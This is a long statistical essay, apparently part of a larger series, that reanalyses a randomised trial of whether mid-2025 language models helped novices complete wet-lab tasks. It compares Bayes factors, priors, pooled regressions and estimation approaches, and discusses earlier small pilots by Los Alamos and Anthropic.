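The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 77 people to forecast the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report median forecasts of 12% for the internet-only arm and 27% for the AI arm. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had medians of 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists expected 30% and 40%. The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between.

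All these groups expected too many completions in both arms. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement. The trial therefore produced two findings, a comparison between the arms and an estimate of how often novices succeed with the internet alone. A Bayes factor for uplift should use the comparison without being distorted by earlier mistakes about that success rate.

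### Taking the expected rates literally

The simplest calculation uses the planning figures unchanged. H0 is that people in both arms succeed 18.8% of the time. H1 is that the rate is 18.8% in the internet-only arm and 40.4% in the AI arm. The internet-only rate is the same under both hypotheses, so that arm cancels out of the Bayes factor.

If each of 77 people succeeds with probability q, the probability of exactly four successes is a constant times q⁴ × (1 − q)⁷³. The constant also cancels, which leaves

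BF01 = (0.188/0.404)⁴ × (0.812/0.596)⁷³ = 0.047 × 6.4 billion ≈ 300 million

The forecasters' medians give a Bayes factor of (0.12/0.27)⁴ × (0.88/0.73)⁷³, or about 33,000. Neither figure appears in the trial paper or the forecasting study. Like all the Bayes factors in this section, both were calculated from the published counts and rates.

The first figure is about three million times the boundary for "decisive" evidence, from a trial in which nine people succeeded. It is so large because H1 predicts about 31 completions in the AI arm and H0 predicts about 14, and there were only four. Both predictions were badly wrong, but H0's was closer, so the Bayes factor favors H0 even though H0 is itself almost untenable. If the rate really were 18.8%, the probability of exactly four completions among 77 people would be about 0.0004.

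This can be misleading. Suppose that eight people in the AI arm and one in the internet-only arm had finished. Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.018, and most readers would conclude that the models helped. The calculation with the planning figures would still favour no uplift by about 4 million to 1, because eight is also much closer to the 14 completions expected without uplift than to the 31 expected with it. That calculation measures whether the AI arm had a low completion rate, which it did mainly because the tasks were harder than anyone expected.

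The virologists forecast only a modest uplift, from 30% to 40%. Taken literally, those rates give a BF01 of about 24,000, although the trial could hardly detect the risk ratio of 1.33 that they imply. The Bayes factor is so large almost entirely because the virologists overestimated how well novices would do.

### Fixing the comparison rate at what the trial observed

An obvious repair is to replace the mistaken comparison rate with the observed one and keep only the expected ratio. The planned ratio was 40.4/18.8, or 2.15. Applied to the observed 6.6%, it gives an AI-arm rate of 14.1%, or about 11 completions among 77 people. Then

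BF01 = (1/2.15)⁴ × (0.934/0.859)⁷³ = 0.047 × 476 ≈ 22

This is far more sensible than 300 million but still too high, because it treats 6.6% as the known rate at which novices succeed without AI. That rate is an estimate based on five successes. Its Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion that Hong and colleagues used for each arm, runs from 2.8% to 14.5%.

The uncertainty matters because H1 fits the data better if the internet-only rate is below 6.6%. If AI slightly more than doubles the chance of success, the nine completions are best explained by an internet-only rate of about 3.7% and an AI rate of about 8%. Those rates predict roughly three completions in the internet-only arm and six in the AI arm, against an observed five and four. A deviation of that size is common with so few people. Fixing the rate at 6.6% rules out this explanation. It also uses the five internet-only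 completions twice, once to set the rate and again as the result the AI arm is compared with.

### Letting the comparison rate be unknown

The comparison rate can be removed from the calculation altogether by conditioning on the total. Nine people finished, and the two hypotheses make different predictions about how the nine should divide between the arms. If the model makes no difference, each completion has a 77/153 chance of coming from the AI arm, or 50.3%. If the risk ratio is r, the AI arm produces r completions for each one that an equal number of internet-only participants would produce, and the chance becomes

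p = 77r / (77r + 76)

For a doubling, p is 154/230, or 67%. The Bayes factor compares the probabilities of four completions in the AI arm and five outside it:

BF01 = (0.503⁴ × 0.497⁵) / (0.670⁴ × 0.330⁵) ≈ 2.5

For any other ratio the expression simplifies to

BF01 = [(77r + 76)/153]⁹ / r⁴

The table compares this with the values from the previous method, which fixes the comparison rate at 6.6%. The plan implies the ratio of 2.15, and the forecasters' medians imply the ratio of 2.25.

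| Risk ratio under H1 | Completions expected in the AI arm, of nine | BF01, rate fixed at 6.6% | BF01, rate unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 13 | 2.5 |
| 2.15 | 6.2 | 22 | 2.9 |
| 2.25 | 6.3 | 33 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 800 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 49 million | 33 |

When the comparison rate is unknown, BF01 passes 3 at a hypothesized risk ratio of about 2.2 and passes 10 at about 3.5. The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not multiply novices' completion rate by four or five, and moderate evidence that they did not triple it. It is only weak evidence against a doubling, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 13%. Someone who gave even odds to "no effect" and "doubles the rate" before the trial would give no effect a 71% probability afterwards.

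The calculation treats completions as falling independently into one arm or the other, which is accurate only when successes are rare. The exact calculation uses odds ratios, and for odds ratios of 2, 3 and 5 it gives 2.4, 6.1 and 29, close to the figures in the table. Conditioning on the total number of completions also discards any information the total holds about uplift, but using that information would require already knowing the comparison rate, and the forecasts show that nobody did.

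A future trial with the same tasks and similar novices could base its prior for the comparison rate on Active Site's internet-only arm. Righetti counts this baseline among the trial's main benefits. With a prior based on 76 people, the Bayes factor would fall between the two columns, and a few such trials would bring it closer to the left-hand one. The organisers would have to keep the tasks, the time allowed and the success criteria the same, since changing any of them could change the baseline.

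### Nine completions carry the information

A trial with 153 participants sounds about four times as informative as the constructed trial of forty. For a rare outcome, however, the number of successes matters much more than the number of people. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio shows why. It is the square root of the sum of four reciprocals, one for each cell of the results:

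s = √(1/4 + 1/73 + 1/5 + 1/71) = 0.69

The terms for the 4 and 5 successes make up 94% of the sum under the root, and the terms for the 144 people who failed make up the other 6%. If each arm had enrolled 1,000 people and still produced four and five completions, s would be 0.67, practically the same.

The result is therefore sensitive to individual participants. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, warns that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". In the formula, when H1 is a doubling, each additional completion in the AI arm multiplies BF01 by 0.75, and each additional completion in the internet-only arm multiplies it by 1.5. Two more completions in the AI arm would have lowered BF01 from 2.5 to 1.4, and two fewer in the internet-only arm would have lowered it to 1.1. Neither change would have made the result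 statistically significant.

### Two default priors, two verdicts

The table above tests one ratio at a time. To get a single Bayes factor, an analyst needs an effect prior over all the ratios, and many will use their software's default. Two defaults are common for comparing proportions, and on the Active Site data they give Bayes factors that differ almost sixfold.

The more popular default gives each arm its own success rate and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, independently of the other arm. The arithmetic is short. With a uniform prior on the rate, every possible number of completions is equally probable beforehand. The AI arm could have had any number from 0 to 77, so four has probability 1/78, and five in the internet-only arm has probability 1/77. H1 therefore gives the data a probability of 1/6,006. Under H0 the arms share one uniform rate, so any total from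 0 to 153 has probability 1/154, and once the total is nine, a split of four and five has probability 0.251. The result is

BF01 = (0.251/154) / (1/6,006) ≈ 9.8

On the verbal scale, this is just short of strong evidence of no uplift.

The other default is a normal prior on the log odds ratio, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This scale treats a doubling and a halving of the odds as equally large changes. The prior gives a 50% probability to odds ratios between about 0.5 and 2, and 95% to those between about 0.14 and 7. With an observed log odds ratio d of −0.25, s of 0.69 and t of 1, the formula from the constructed trial gives a BF01 of 1.7. Restricting the prior to positive uplift raises the BF01 to 2.2, because the AI arm did slightly worse than the internet-only arm.

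So the same nine completions are nearly strong evidence under one standard setting and barely worth mentioning under the other. Neither setting is based on evidence about AI, novices or laboratories.

### Why they disagree

Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, studied this conflict by reanalysing 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with both tests. The median Bayes factor for no effect was 12.30 with independent uniform priors and 4.79 with the prior on the log odds ratio. The gap was widest where the proportions were very low or very high. In comparisons of two vaccines against the human papillomavirus, the uniform priors gave factors around 100, while the log odds ratio test never gave more than 10.

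Their explanation is easiest to follow one arm at a time. Suppose the internet-only result arrives first, with five completions among 76 people. Under H0 the AI arm has the same rate, so we should expect about five completions there too, and the probability of exactly four is about 0.125. Under H1 with independent uniform priors, the internet-only result gives no information about the AI arm. Any number from 0 to 77 is still equally likely, so four has a probability of 1/78, or 0.013. The ratio of the two probabilities is again 9.8.

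Almost anyone would reject that second prediction if they saw it written out. It gives a 50% chance that more than half of the novices with a chatbot will succeed, even though 71 of 76 novices failed with the internet alone. In effect, the uniform prior makes H1 the claim that if AI has any effect, the effect is probably enormous. The Bayes factor therefore penalizes H1 heavily when the AI arm does about as badly as the internet-only arm.

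Dablander and colleagues concluded that the decisive feature is the log-odds scale, rather than the link between the two arms. They tested a prior that tied the two success rates together but kept the difference between them in percentage points, and its Bayes factors followed the same pattern as those from the uniform priors, which don't link the rates. A step from 5% to 10% is a change of about 0.75 in log odds, while a step from 50% to 55% is a change of only 0.20. A prior that favors moderate changes in log odds therefore favors small changes in percentage points when success is rare, and larger ones when it is common. Under the uniform priors, the expected gap is larger at the extremes than in the middle, because a rate near zero has room to move in only one direction.

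The effect is clearest when nobody succeeds. For two groups of 100 people with no successes, Dablander and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 50.75 in favour of no effect with uniform priors and 1.40 with the log-odds prior. If all 153 of Active Site's novices had failed, the uniform priors would have given a BF01 of 39. The conditional calculation would have given 1, because there would have been no completions to compare between groups. Under the uniform priors, a trial too hard for anyone to finish would therefore count as strong evidence that AI gives no uplift, and an organisation could get a reassuring result by setting impossible tasks.

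The choice of prior can also reverse a conclusion. In a large trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people on placebo had a fatal heart attack, against 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. The data favour no effect by nearly 20 to 1 with uniform priors, but favour an effect by more than 5 to 1 with the log-odds prior. Dablander and colleagues attribute the first result to the unrealistically large effects that the uniform priors allow.

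The BF01 of 1.1 given earlier for the task in OpenAI's trial with four successes against one has the same problem, because it also assumed uniform rates. A half-normal prior on the log odds ratio, again with a standard deviation of 1, gives a BF01 of about 0.5, or 2 to 1 in favour of uplift. Both values are weak evidence, but the one based on uniform rates did not show that the counts favoured uplift.

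### Ratios or percentage points

Dablander and colleagues recommend the log-odds test as the default for comparing two proportions, and their case is strong for rare outcomes. A serious counterargument is that safety depends on how many extra people could do harm, which depends on the difference in percentage points. Doubling a rate of 0.1% adds one capable person per thousand who try, while doubling a rate of 10% adds a hundred. If the trial had enrolled 1,000 people per arm and produced the same four and five completions, the log-odds Bayes factor would still be about 1.7, yet the trial would have shown that success with AI is very rare. A policymaker would reasonably find that reassuring, but the Bayes factor would not reflect it.

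Defining H1 explicitly keeps the two scales distinct. A prior in percentage points is legitimate if its width reflects gains that someone considers plausible or important. The uniform prior is flawed because it allows gains of 50 or 80 points. The planning figures and forecasts supply better widths on either scale. Both priors below are half-normal. The standard deviation is the logarithm of the odds ratio that each source implies on the ratio scale, and the expected gap between the arms on the percentage-point scale.

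| Source of the expectation | Internet-only and AI rates | BF01, rates taken literally | BF01, prior from the odds ratio | BF01, prior from the gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial plan | 18.8%, 40.4% | 300 million | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| All forecasters | 12%, 27% | 33,000 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8%, 16% | 48 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Virologists | 30%, 40% | 24,000 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The last column is rough, because the normal approximation works poorly with four and five successes. The ratio of two medians may also differ from the median of the forecasters' own ratios.

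When the prior includes only the expected effect and not the expected comparison rate, the Bayes factors that ranged from 48 to 300 million fall to between 1.4 and 7.5. The forecasters' medians imply an odds ratio of 2.7, whose natural logarithm is almost exactly 1. The default log-odds prior therefore happens to match what informed people expected of the trial, so its one-sided Bayes factor of 2.2 can be the main result without relying on convention to justify the prior.

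The percentage-point priors give higher factors, and they probably overstate the evidence from this trial. A forecaster who expected AI to raise completion from 12% to 27% had in mind tasks that one novice in eight could do unaided. Only one in fifteen could do this trial's tasks unaided, so a gain of 15 points would more than triple the rate. If the forecaster had known how hard the tasks were, they would presumably have predicted a smaller gain in points. It is more natural to assume that the odds ratio stays the same on harder tasks, but that could also be wrong, since the models might help most with the steps that stop nearly everyone.

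For rare outcomes, the most defensible default is a one-sided prior on the log odds ratio, with its standard deviation set from an expected ratio recorded before the data came in. Where the decision depends on a gain in points, the analyst should also set a prior on that gain and report both versions. Dablander and colleagues warn that varying the settings within one family of priors can make a result look robust when it isn't. For 12 of their 39 tests, no reasonable setting of the uniform family gave answers close to those from the log-odds family, so a sensitivity check within either family would have missed the disagreement.

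### What the word "null" was worth

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards, from the observed internet-only rate, that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. With that power, the rule for bare null results gives a BF01 of about 1.5 and 3.5, respectively. Fisher's exact test gives false positives less often than its nominal 5% when successes are few, but correcting for that could raise these figures to at most 1.6 and 3.7.

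The actual counts give Bayes factors of 2.4 and 6.1 for the same two odds ratios. The counts are stronger evidence than the label "not significant", which would also have covered splits of six to three or seven to two that favour a doubling of the rate. With exactly nine completions, an AI that doubled novices' chances would have produced a significant split only about 15% of the time. The reported power is higher because it allows for the extra completions that a helpful model would usually have caused.

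Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". By these figures, the claim holds for the main outcome if "substantially" means by a factor of four or five, and it has moderate support at a factor of three. Whether the models doubled completion remains unresolved. The 95% interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62 and includes both the ratio that the trial was designed to detect and the one that forecasters expected. The separate tasks, on which far more people succeeded, provide further evidence about smaller effects.

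Hong and colleagues are more guarded about the main outcome in their discussion. They call the trial underpowered and attribute this to completion rates well below what expert consultation and pilot testing had led them to expect. They write that access to the models did not improve completion of the core tasks, "though low event rates in both arms limit informativeness".

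## The Active Site trial's separate tasks: testing or estimating

Only nine people finished the whole sequence in the Active Site trial, too few to settle whether AI doubles a novice's chance of success. Far more participants succeeded at the trial's five separate tasks. The first was micropipetting, or accurately measuring very small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling DNA) and virus production. The last was RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a particular RNA molecule a sample contained.

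Hong and colleagues tested each task with a one-sided Fisher's exact test and published no Bayes factors. The Bayes factors in the last column below are calculated from the counts. They use the same one-sided prior that gave 2.2 for the main outcome, a half-normal with a standard deviation of 1 on the log odds ratio.

| Task | Internet-only arm (76 people) | AI arm (77 people) | p-value | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
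| Micropipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 0.059 | 0.44 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.75 | 3.4 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| RNA quantification | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 0.29 | 0.99 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but all five results are null. The Bayes factors give moderate evidence of no uplift for cloning and almost no evidence either way for three other tasks, while the one for cell culture leans towards uplift.

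For cell culture, the odds of success were 53 to 24 with AI and 42 to 34 without, an odds ratio of 1.79. The log odds ratio is 0.58, with a standard error of 0.34. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a BF01 of 0.83. Excluding negative effects from the prior lowers the BF01 to 0.44, which is 2.3 to 1 in favour of uplift. Starting from even odds, this gives a 70% probability that AI helps with cell culture.

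Whether the cell culture result was null depended on the choice between two reasonable tests. Hong and colleagues first registered an ordinary z-test for comparing proportions. Before they knew who was in which arm, they switched to Fisher's test, because successes were too rare on some outcomes for the z-test to be reliable. On the cell culture counts, the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.042, which would have been significant. The paper's abstract reports no significant difference on any individual task, while its discussion states that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". Evidence of 2.3 to 1 is too weak to support the claim in the discussion, and the abstract doesn't indicate which way the evidence points.

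Two other results suggest that AI helped with cell culture, though they come from the same people growing the same cells. The AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without (p = 0.025), which gives a Bayes factor of about 5 to 1 for uplift. That comparison excludes people after randomisation, so the arms may no longer be alike.

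The planners had expected the smallest gain of the three core tasks in cell culture, where their simulations put success at 53% without AI and 58% with it. They had expected the largest gain in cloning, from 58.5% to 85.5%. A prior scaled to the expected gain in cell culture still gives about 2.1 to 1 for uplift, so the evidence there doesn't depend much on the prior's width. For cloning, a prior scaled to the expected gain raises BF01 from 3.4 to 4.8. Chat logs suggest that AI didn't help with cloning because participants needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend fragments, which the models often got wrong.

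### The best of five

The cell culture result stands out partly because it is the largest of five. If AI made no difference to any task, and the tasks were unrelated, at least one of the five would reach a p-value of 0.059 or lower about 26% of the time. Unlike OpenAI, Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. Leaving out the correction suits a safety test, but readers then have to discount the largest result themselves.

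A Bayes factor can include a discount for testing five tasks. Let H1 be the claim that AI helps with exactly one of the tasks, and that each task is equally likely to be that one. If the tasks are treated as independent, the Bayes factor for H1 is the average of the five tasks' Bayes factors, (0.65 + 2.30 + 0.29 + 1.15 + 1.01)/5, or about 1.1. A reader who had no reason to single out cell culture beforehand has learned almost nothing about whether AI helps with one of the tasks.

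The tasks are also linked, so the four positive results count as fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 in the AI arm (26%) and 9 of 42 in the internet-only arm (21%) produced virus. Nearly half of the AI arm's overall 6-point lead in virus production comes from more of its participants succeeding at cell culture.

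### Pooling the five tasks

Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a single regression to all the tasks together. They did this after seeing the results, because so few people had completed the harder tasks, and they label it post hoc.

The regression predicts 765 results, a pass or a fail for each of 153 people on each of five tasks. The log odds of a pass are the sum of the task's difficulty, the effect of AI on that task and the person's skill. The skill term is a random effect, meaning that each person's value comes from a bell curve whose width the data determine. The regression includes it because someone who handles cells well probably handles DNA well too, and counting that person's five results as independent observations would repeat the mistake of counting RAND's team members that way.

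In the model, the effects of AI on the five tasks also come from a common bell curve, with its own average and width. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It is a compromise between analysing each task alone and assuming that AI helps equally with all of them. Each task's estimate moves towards the average, and moves further if the task supplied little data, so the best of the five results is automatically discounted. For example, if the true log odds ratios vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, a simple version of the calculation, without the skill term, lowers the odds ratio for cell culture from 1.79 to about 1.55 and raises the one for cloning from 0.82 to about 1.17.

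Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the regression, with and without the skill term and with and without pooling across tasks. They chose between them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how much probability a regression assigns to each result when fitted to all the others. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so higher is better.

| Version | Cross-validation score |
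|---|---|
| Skill term, pooled tasks | −309.0 |
| Skill term, separate tasks | −310.8 |
| No skill term, pooled tasks | −362.7 |
| No skill term, separate tasks | −364.9 |

The skill term clearly improves the model's predictions, raising the typical probability given to a left-out result from about 62% to 67%. Pooling improves this score by only about 2 points, so the main reason to pool is the judgement that AI's help with one laboratory task should resemble its help with another. The overall estimate was similar in all four versions, though the estimates for individual tasks differed.

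The regression also needs priors. Hong and colleagues used weakly informative ones, which make absurd values unlikely but otherwise let the data dominate. The paper doesn't specify them, although the analysis code is public. They probably matter most for estimating how much AI's effect varies between tasks, since five tasks provide little information about that.

The analysis produced 4,000 simulated draws, each a plausible combination of values for all the unknown quantities. For each draw, the analysts computed the risk ratio for a new person on a new task of the same kind. The ratios averaged 1.42, with 95% of them between 0.74 and 2.62, and 85.5% exceeded 1. The upper limit of 2.62 matches the upper limit of the raw interval for the main outcome only by coincidence.

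For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The regression estimates the chance of finishing all three from how people did on every task, so the raw counts of four completions against five have little effect on the result. This is efficient if AI's help carries over between tasks. If AI helps people grow cells but not assemble DNA, and DNA assembly is the step that stops them, the estimate of 1.32 overstates how much AI would help a would-be attacker, and the raw counts are more informative.

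### What the 85.5% measures

The 85.5% is the probability that AI helps rather than hinders, given that it does one or the other, which statisticians call a probability of direction. The calculation does not compare uplift with no effect, because the regression spreads its prior over a continuous range of effects, so an effect of exactly zero has zero probability both before and after the data. If the prior was symmetric, the odds of 85.5 to 14.5 mean that the data favour help over hindrance by about 6 to 1.

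Cell culture shows how far apart the two measures can be. With the same normal prior on the log odds ratio, the probability that AI helps rather than hinders is 95%. The Bayes factor for uplift against no uplift is 2.3, which at even prior odds gives 70%. A simple formula connects them:

Bayes factor for positive uplift = 2 × probability of direction × two-sided Bayes factor for an effect

For cell culture this is 2 × 0.949 × 1.21, or 2.3. The factor of 2 comes from the symmetric prior, which puts half its weight on positive effects, so the data can at most double the support for positive effects relative to the full prior.

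A probability of direction can't provide evidence of no uplift. If the two arms had performed identically on cell culture, it would be 50%. With a hundred times as many participants and the same result, it would still be 50%, while BF01 would rise from about 3 to about 30. If the AI gave no uplift, about one trial in seven would still produce a probability of direction of 85.5% or more.

A Bayes factor for the pooled analysis requires an approximation. A normal curve on the logarithm of the risk ratio, fitted to the ends of the published interval, is centred on a ratio of 1.39 with a standard deviation of 0.32. It puts 84.8% of the probability above 1, close to the published 85.5%. With the curve's centre and standard deviation as the estimate and standard error, a half-normal prior scaled to a risk ratio of 2 gives a BF01 of 0.93. A prior half as wide gives 0.7, and one nearly 1.5 times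 as wide gives 1.2. The pooled data are about equally probable whether AI helps novices or not, and someone who began with a 50% probability that AI helps would end near 52%.

### The dispute between estimating and testing

Many statisticians would say that the last calculation answers a question not worth asking. According to *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (2020), the psychologists John Kruschke and Torrin Liddell argued in 2018 that testing a precise hypothesis such as "exactly zero" is unsuitable in many realistic settings. They prefer to estimate the effect and compare it with a range of negligible effects, called the region of practical equivalence. If the 95% interval lies wholly inside the region, the researcher accepts that the effect is negligible. If it lies wholly outside, the researcher concludes that the effect is real, and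 if it overlaps the edge, the researcher withholds judgement. Andrew Gelman, who helped develop the cross-validation method that Hong and colleagues used, is also a well-known critic of testing effects against exactly zero.

Advocates of estimation mainly object that a Bayes factor depends heavily on the effect prior, while an estimate usually doesn't. *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) describes this lower sensitivity to the prior as an important advantage of the region of practical equivalence. The trial's cell culture result supports the objection.

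| Prior SD of the log odds ratio | BF01, positive uplift only | Estimated odds ratio | Probability that AI helps rather than hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.49 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.68 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.76 | 96% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.79 | 96% |

From the second row down, the estimate hardly changes, but the Bayes factor shifts from 2.3:1 in favour of uplift to 3.5:1 in favour of no uplift.

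In *A Review of Issues About Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing*, Tendeiro and Kiers (2019) listed 11 problems with Bayes factors for exact nulls, although they considered Bayes factors an improvement on p-values. In *My Current Views Over the Bayes Factor*, a talk in Tokyo, Tendeiro (2019) presented a companion paper titled "With Bayesian estimation one can get all that Bayes factors offer, and more".

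The defenders reply that estimating and testing are different tasks. In *Bayesian Benefits for the Pragmatic Researcher*, Wagenmakers, Morey and Lee class working out a criminal's IQ as estimation, since everyone has some IQ, and measuring how far the data support a null hypothesis as testing. Estimation assumes that there is something to estimate. Van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Advantages Masquerading as “Issues” in Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, argue that several of the 11 problems are strengths, and they dispute that a full posterior distribution gives "a more complete picture" than a test. On this view, the last row of the table is not a problem, because under a prior that wide, million-fold changes in the odds are ordinary. Tendeiro and Kiers (2022) defended their original list in *On the white, the black, and the many shades of gray*.

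Part of the disagreement disappears when H0 covers a range of small effects instead of a single point. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) links the two methods for that case. The Bayes factor is the posterior odds that the effect lies inside the region divided by the prior odds. If a trial reports only the posterior probability, readers can't tell how much of it came from the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, adds that a Bayes factor in favour of exactly zero doesn't by itself show that the effect is negligible.

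### What a safety team could conclude

A safety team working by estimation would choose the size of uplift that matters to it, then calculate the probability that AI's uplift exceeds that size. The fitted curve gives these probabilities for a typical task. The last column comes from a curve fitted in the same way to the interval for the three core tasks. All of these figures are approximations, and none comes from the paper.

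| Risk ratio that would matter | Probability of exceeding it, typical task | Probability of exceeding it, all three core tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 63% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 7% |
| 3 | 1% | under 1% |

The 13% for a doubling is the share of the bell curve above 0.69, the logarithm of 2, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the curve's centre at 0.33. Under Kruschke's rule, a team worried about a tripling could accept that uplift on a typical task is negligible, because the whole interval from 0.74 to 2.62 lies below 3. A team worried about a doubling would have to remain undecided, because the interval includes 2.

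Bayes factors lead to much the same conclusions at these thresholds. The pooled data favour no uplift over an uplift of exactly three times by about 10 to 1. They favour no uplift over a doubling by only 1.1 to 1, because the estimate of 1.39 is almost exactly halfway between 1 and 2 on a logarithmic scale. The main outcome alone gave a factor of 2.5, so including the separate tasks removes most of the already weak evidence against a doubling.

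The probability that AI more than doubles success on a typical task is 13% under estimation, but about 5% if the team gives a 50% prior probability to exactly zero uplift and uses the half-normal prior scaled to a doubling for the rest. Most of the difference comes from the probability placed on zero, so a team that relies on an exact zero to reach the lower number should be prepared to defend that choice. Estimation is the better tool here for deciding how large the uplift is. The Bayes factor is still useful as a check on the claim that AI helps at all, because the 85.5% appears to support that claim more strongly than it does.

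Percentage points may be more natural units for such a threshold. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find, without tying it to a particular outcome. The interval for the whole core sequence ends at 6.9 points, so the trial largely excludes a 15-point gain on that outcome. For cell culture, the observed gain was 13.6 points and the interval runs from −1.8 to 28.1, so a 15-point gain is quite plausible.

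### Counting steps instead of finished tasks

Counting only finished tasks puts someone who assembled one of the two required DNA molecules in the same category as someone who never ordered materials. Active Site explains in its public summary that differences are easier to detect when success rates are closer to 50%, but only cell culture had a completion rate really near that. To get more information from the other tasks, Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded the furthest step each person reached. The cloning steps, for example, run from starting work through requesting the right materials to submitting two flawless molecules.

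The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final completion of cloning. Like the five tasks in OpenAI's trial, the steps are not independent, because participants must pass the earlier steps to reach a later one.

Hong and colleagues analysed each task with an ordinal regression, which estimates a single odds ratio for getting further through the task. The probability that AI helped rather than hindered ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks, but these probabilities describe only the direction of the effect. If the log odds ratio has a standard error of about 0.3, roughly what 153 people spread over several steps would provide, and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, then 96.4% corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.8 in favour of uplift, and 80.9% to about 1.5 in favour of no uplift. A result that gives an 81% probability of a positive effect can therefore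 be weak evidence for no effect.

The gain in precision is large. Reducing the main outcome's standard error from 0.69 to 0.3 by recruitment alone would take about five times as many people. Even one intermediate milestone helps. In RNA quantification, 14 people in the AI arm and 7 in the internet-only arm produced a correct standard curve, the set of reference measurements the task depends on. Those counts give a Bayes factor of about 2.2 in favour of uplift, while the counts for the finished task give almost exactly 1. The milestones were pre-registered, but the finer steps belong to the exploratory analysis and deserve more caution.

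Steps are also further from the harm the trial is meant to represent. The regression assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step, which fits cloning badly because the AI arm led there until the end, when it fell behind. AI users first requested materials sooner but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as everyone else, so part of their early lead may be a readiness to start. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to succeed eventually, and an attacker may have more than eight weeks, but their trial couldn't test that. Using progress as the main outcome of a future trial would first require deciding how many extra steps count as meaningful uplift. An odds ratio for reaching a later step also doesn't translate into a number of people who could finish.

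## How large a trial must be for a null result to count

Even with 153 participants, the Active Site trial couldn't settle whether AI doubles a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks. Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. Hong and colleagues describe them as short, limited to ten participants or fewer, or both.

### The smallest trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to insert a gene into bacteria, get the bacteria to make the protein it encodes, and prepare a sample for a chemical analysis that would detect the protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The work took three days, and everyone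 had two attempts. A specialist gave brief help to people who got stuck.

The AI arm did better on every measure, but no difference was close to statistically significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues published no Bayes factors, so those in the last column were calculated from their counts. The calculation uses the same one-sided prior as the main outcome of the Active Site trial, a half-normal with a standard deviation of 1 on the log odds ratio.

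| Outcome | Internet-only arm (5 people) | AI arm (5 people) | One-sided p-value | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Analysis detected the protein | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.9 |

The first-attempt results favour uplift by about 1.7 to 1, and the other two outcomes are almost no evidence either way. With five people in each arm, the AI arm would have needed at least four more successes than the internet-only arm for a significant result.

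Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a smaller trial of its own model, a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only arm. If all eight had succeeded at everything, BF01 would have been exactly 1 for any odds ratio, because a model can't raise a success rate of 100%. Anthropic therefore didn't treat the pilot as strong evidence either way, but concluded that a lack of hands-on skill may hold novices back less than many people assume. It then co-sponsored a larger study, which became the Active Site trial.

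The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a language model, and that models make non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The second claim compares people with and without a model, but on writing rather than bench work. The first covers only people with a model, and their success alone doesn't show uplift, since 42 of 76 people in the Active Site trial grew cells successfully with only the internet. A Bayes factor needs the number of people and the number of successes in both arms.

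### Whether such trials should test anything

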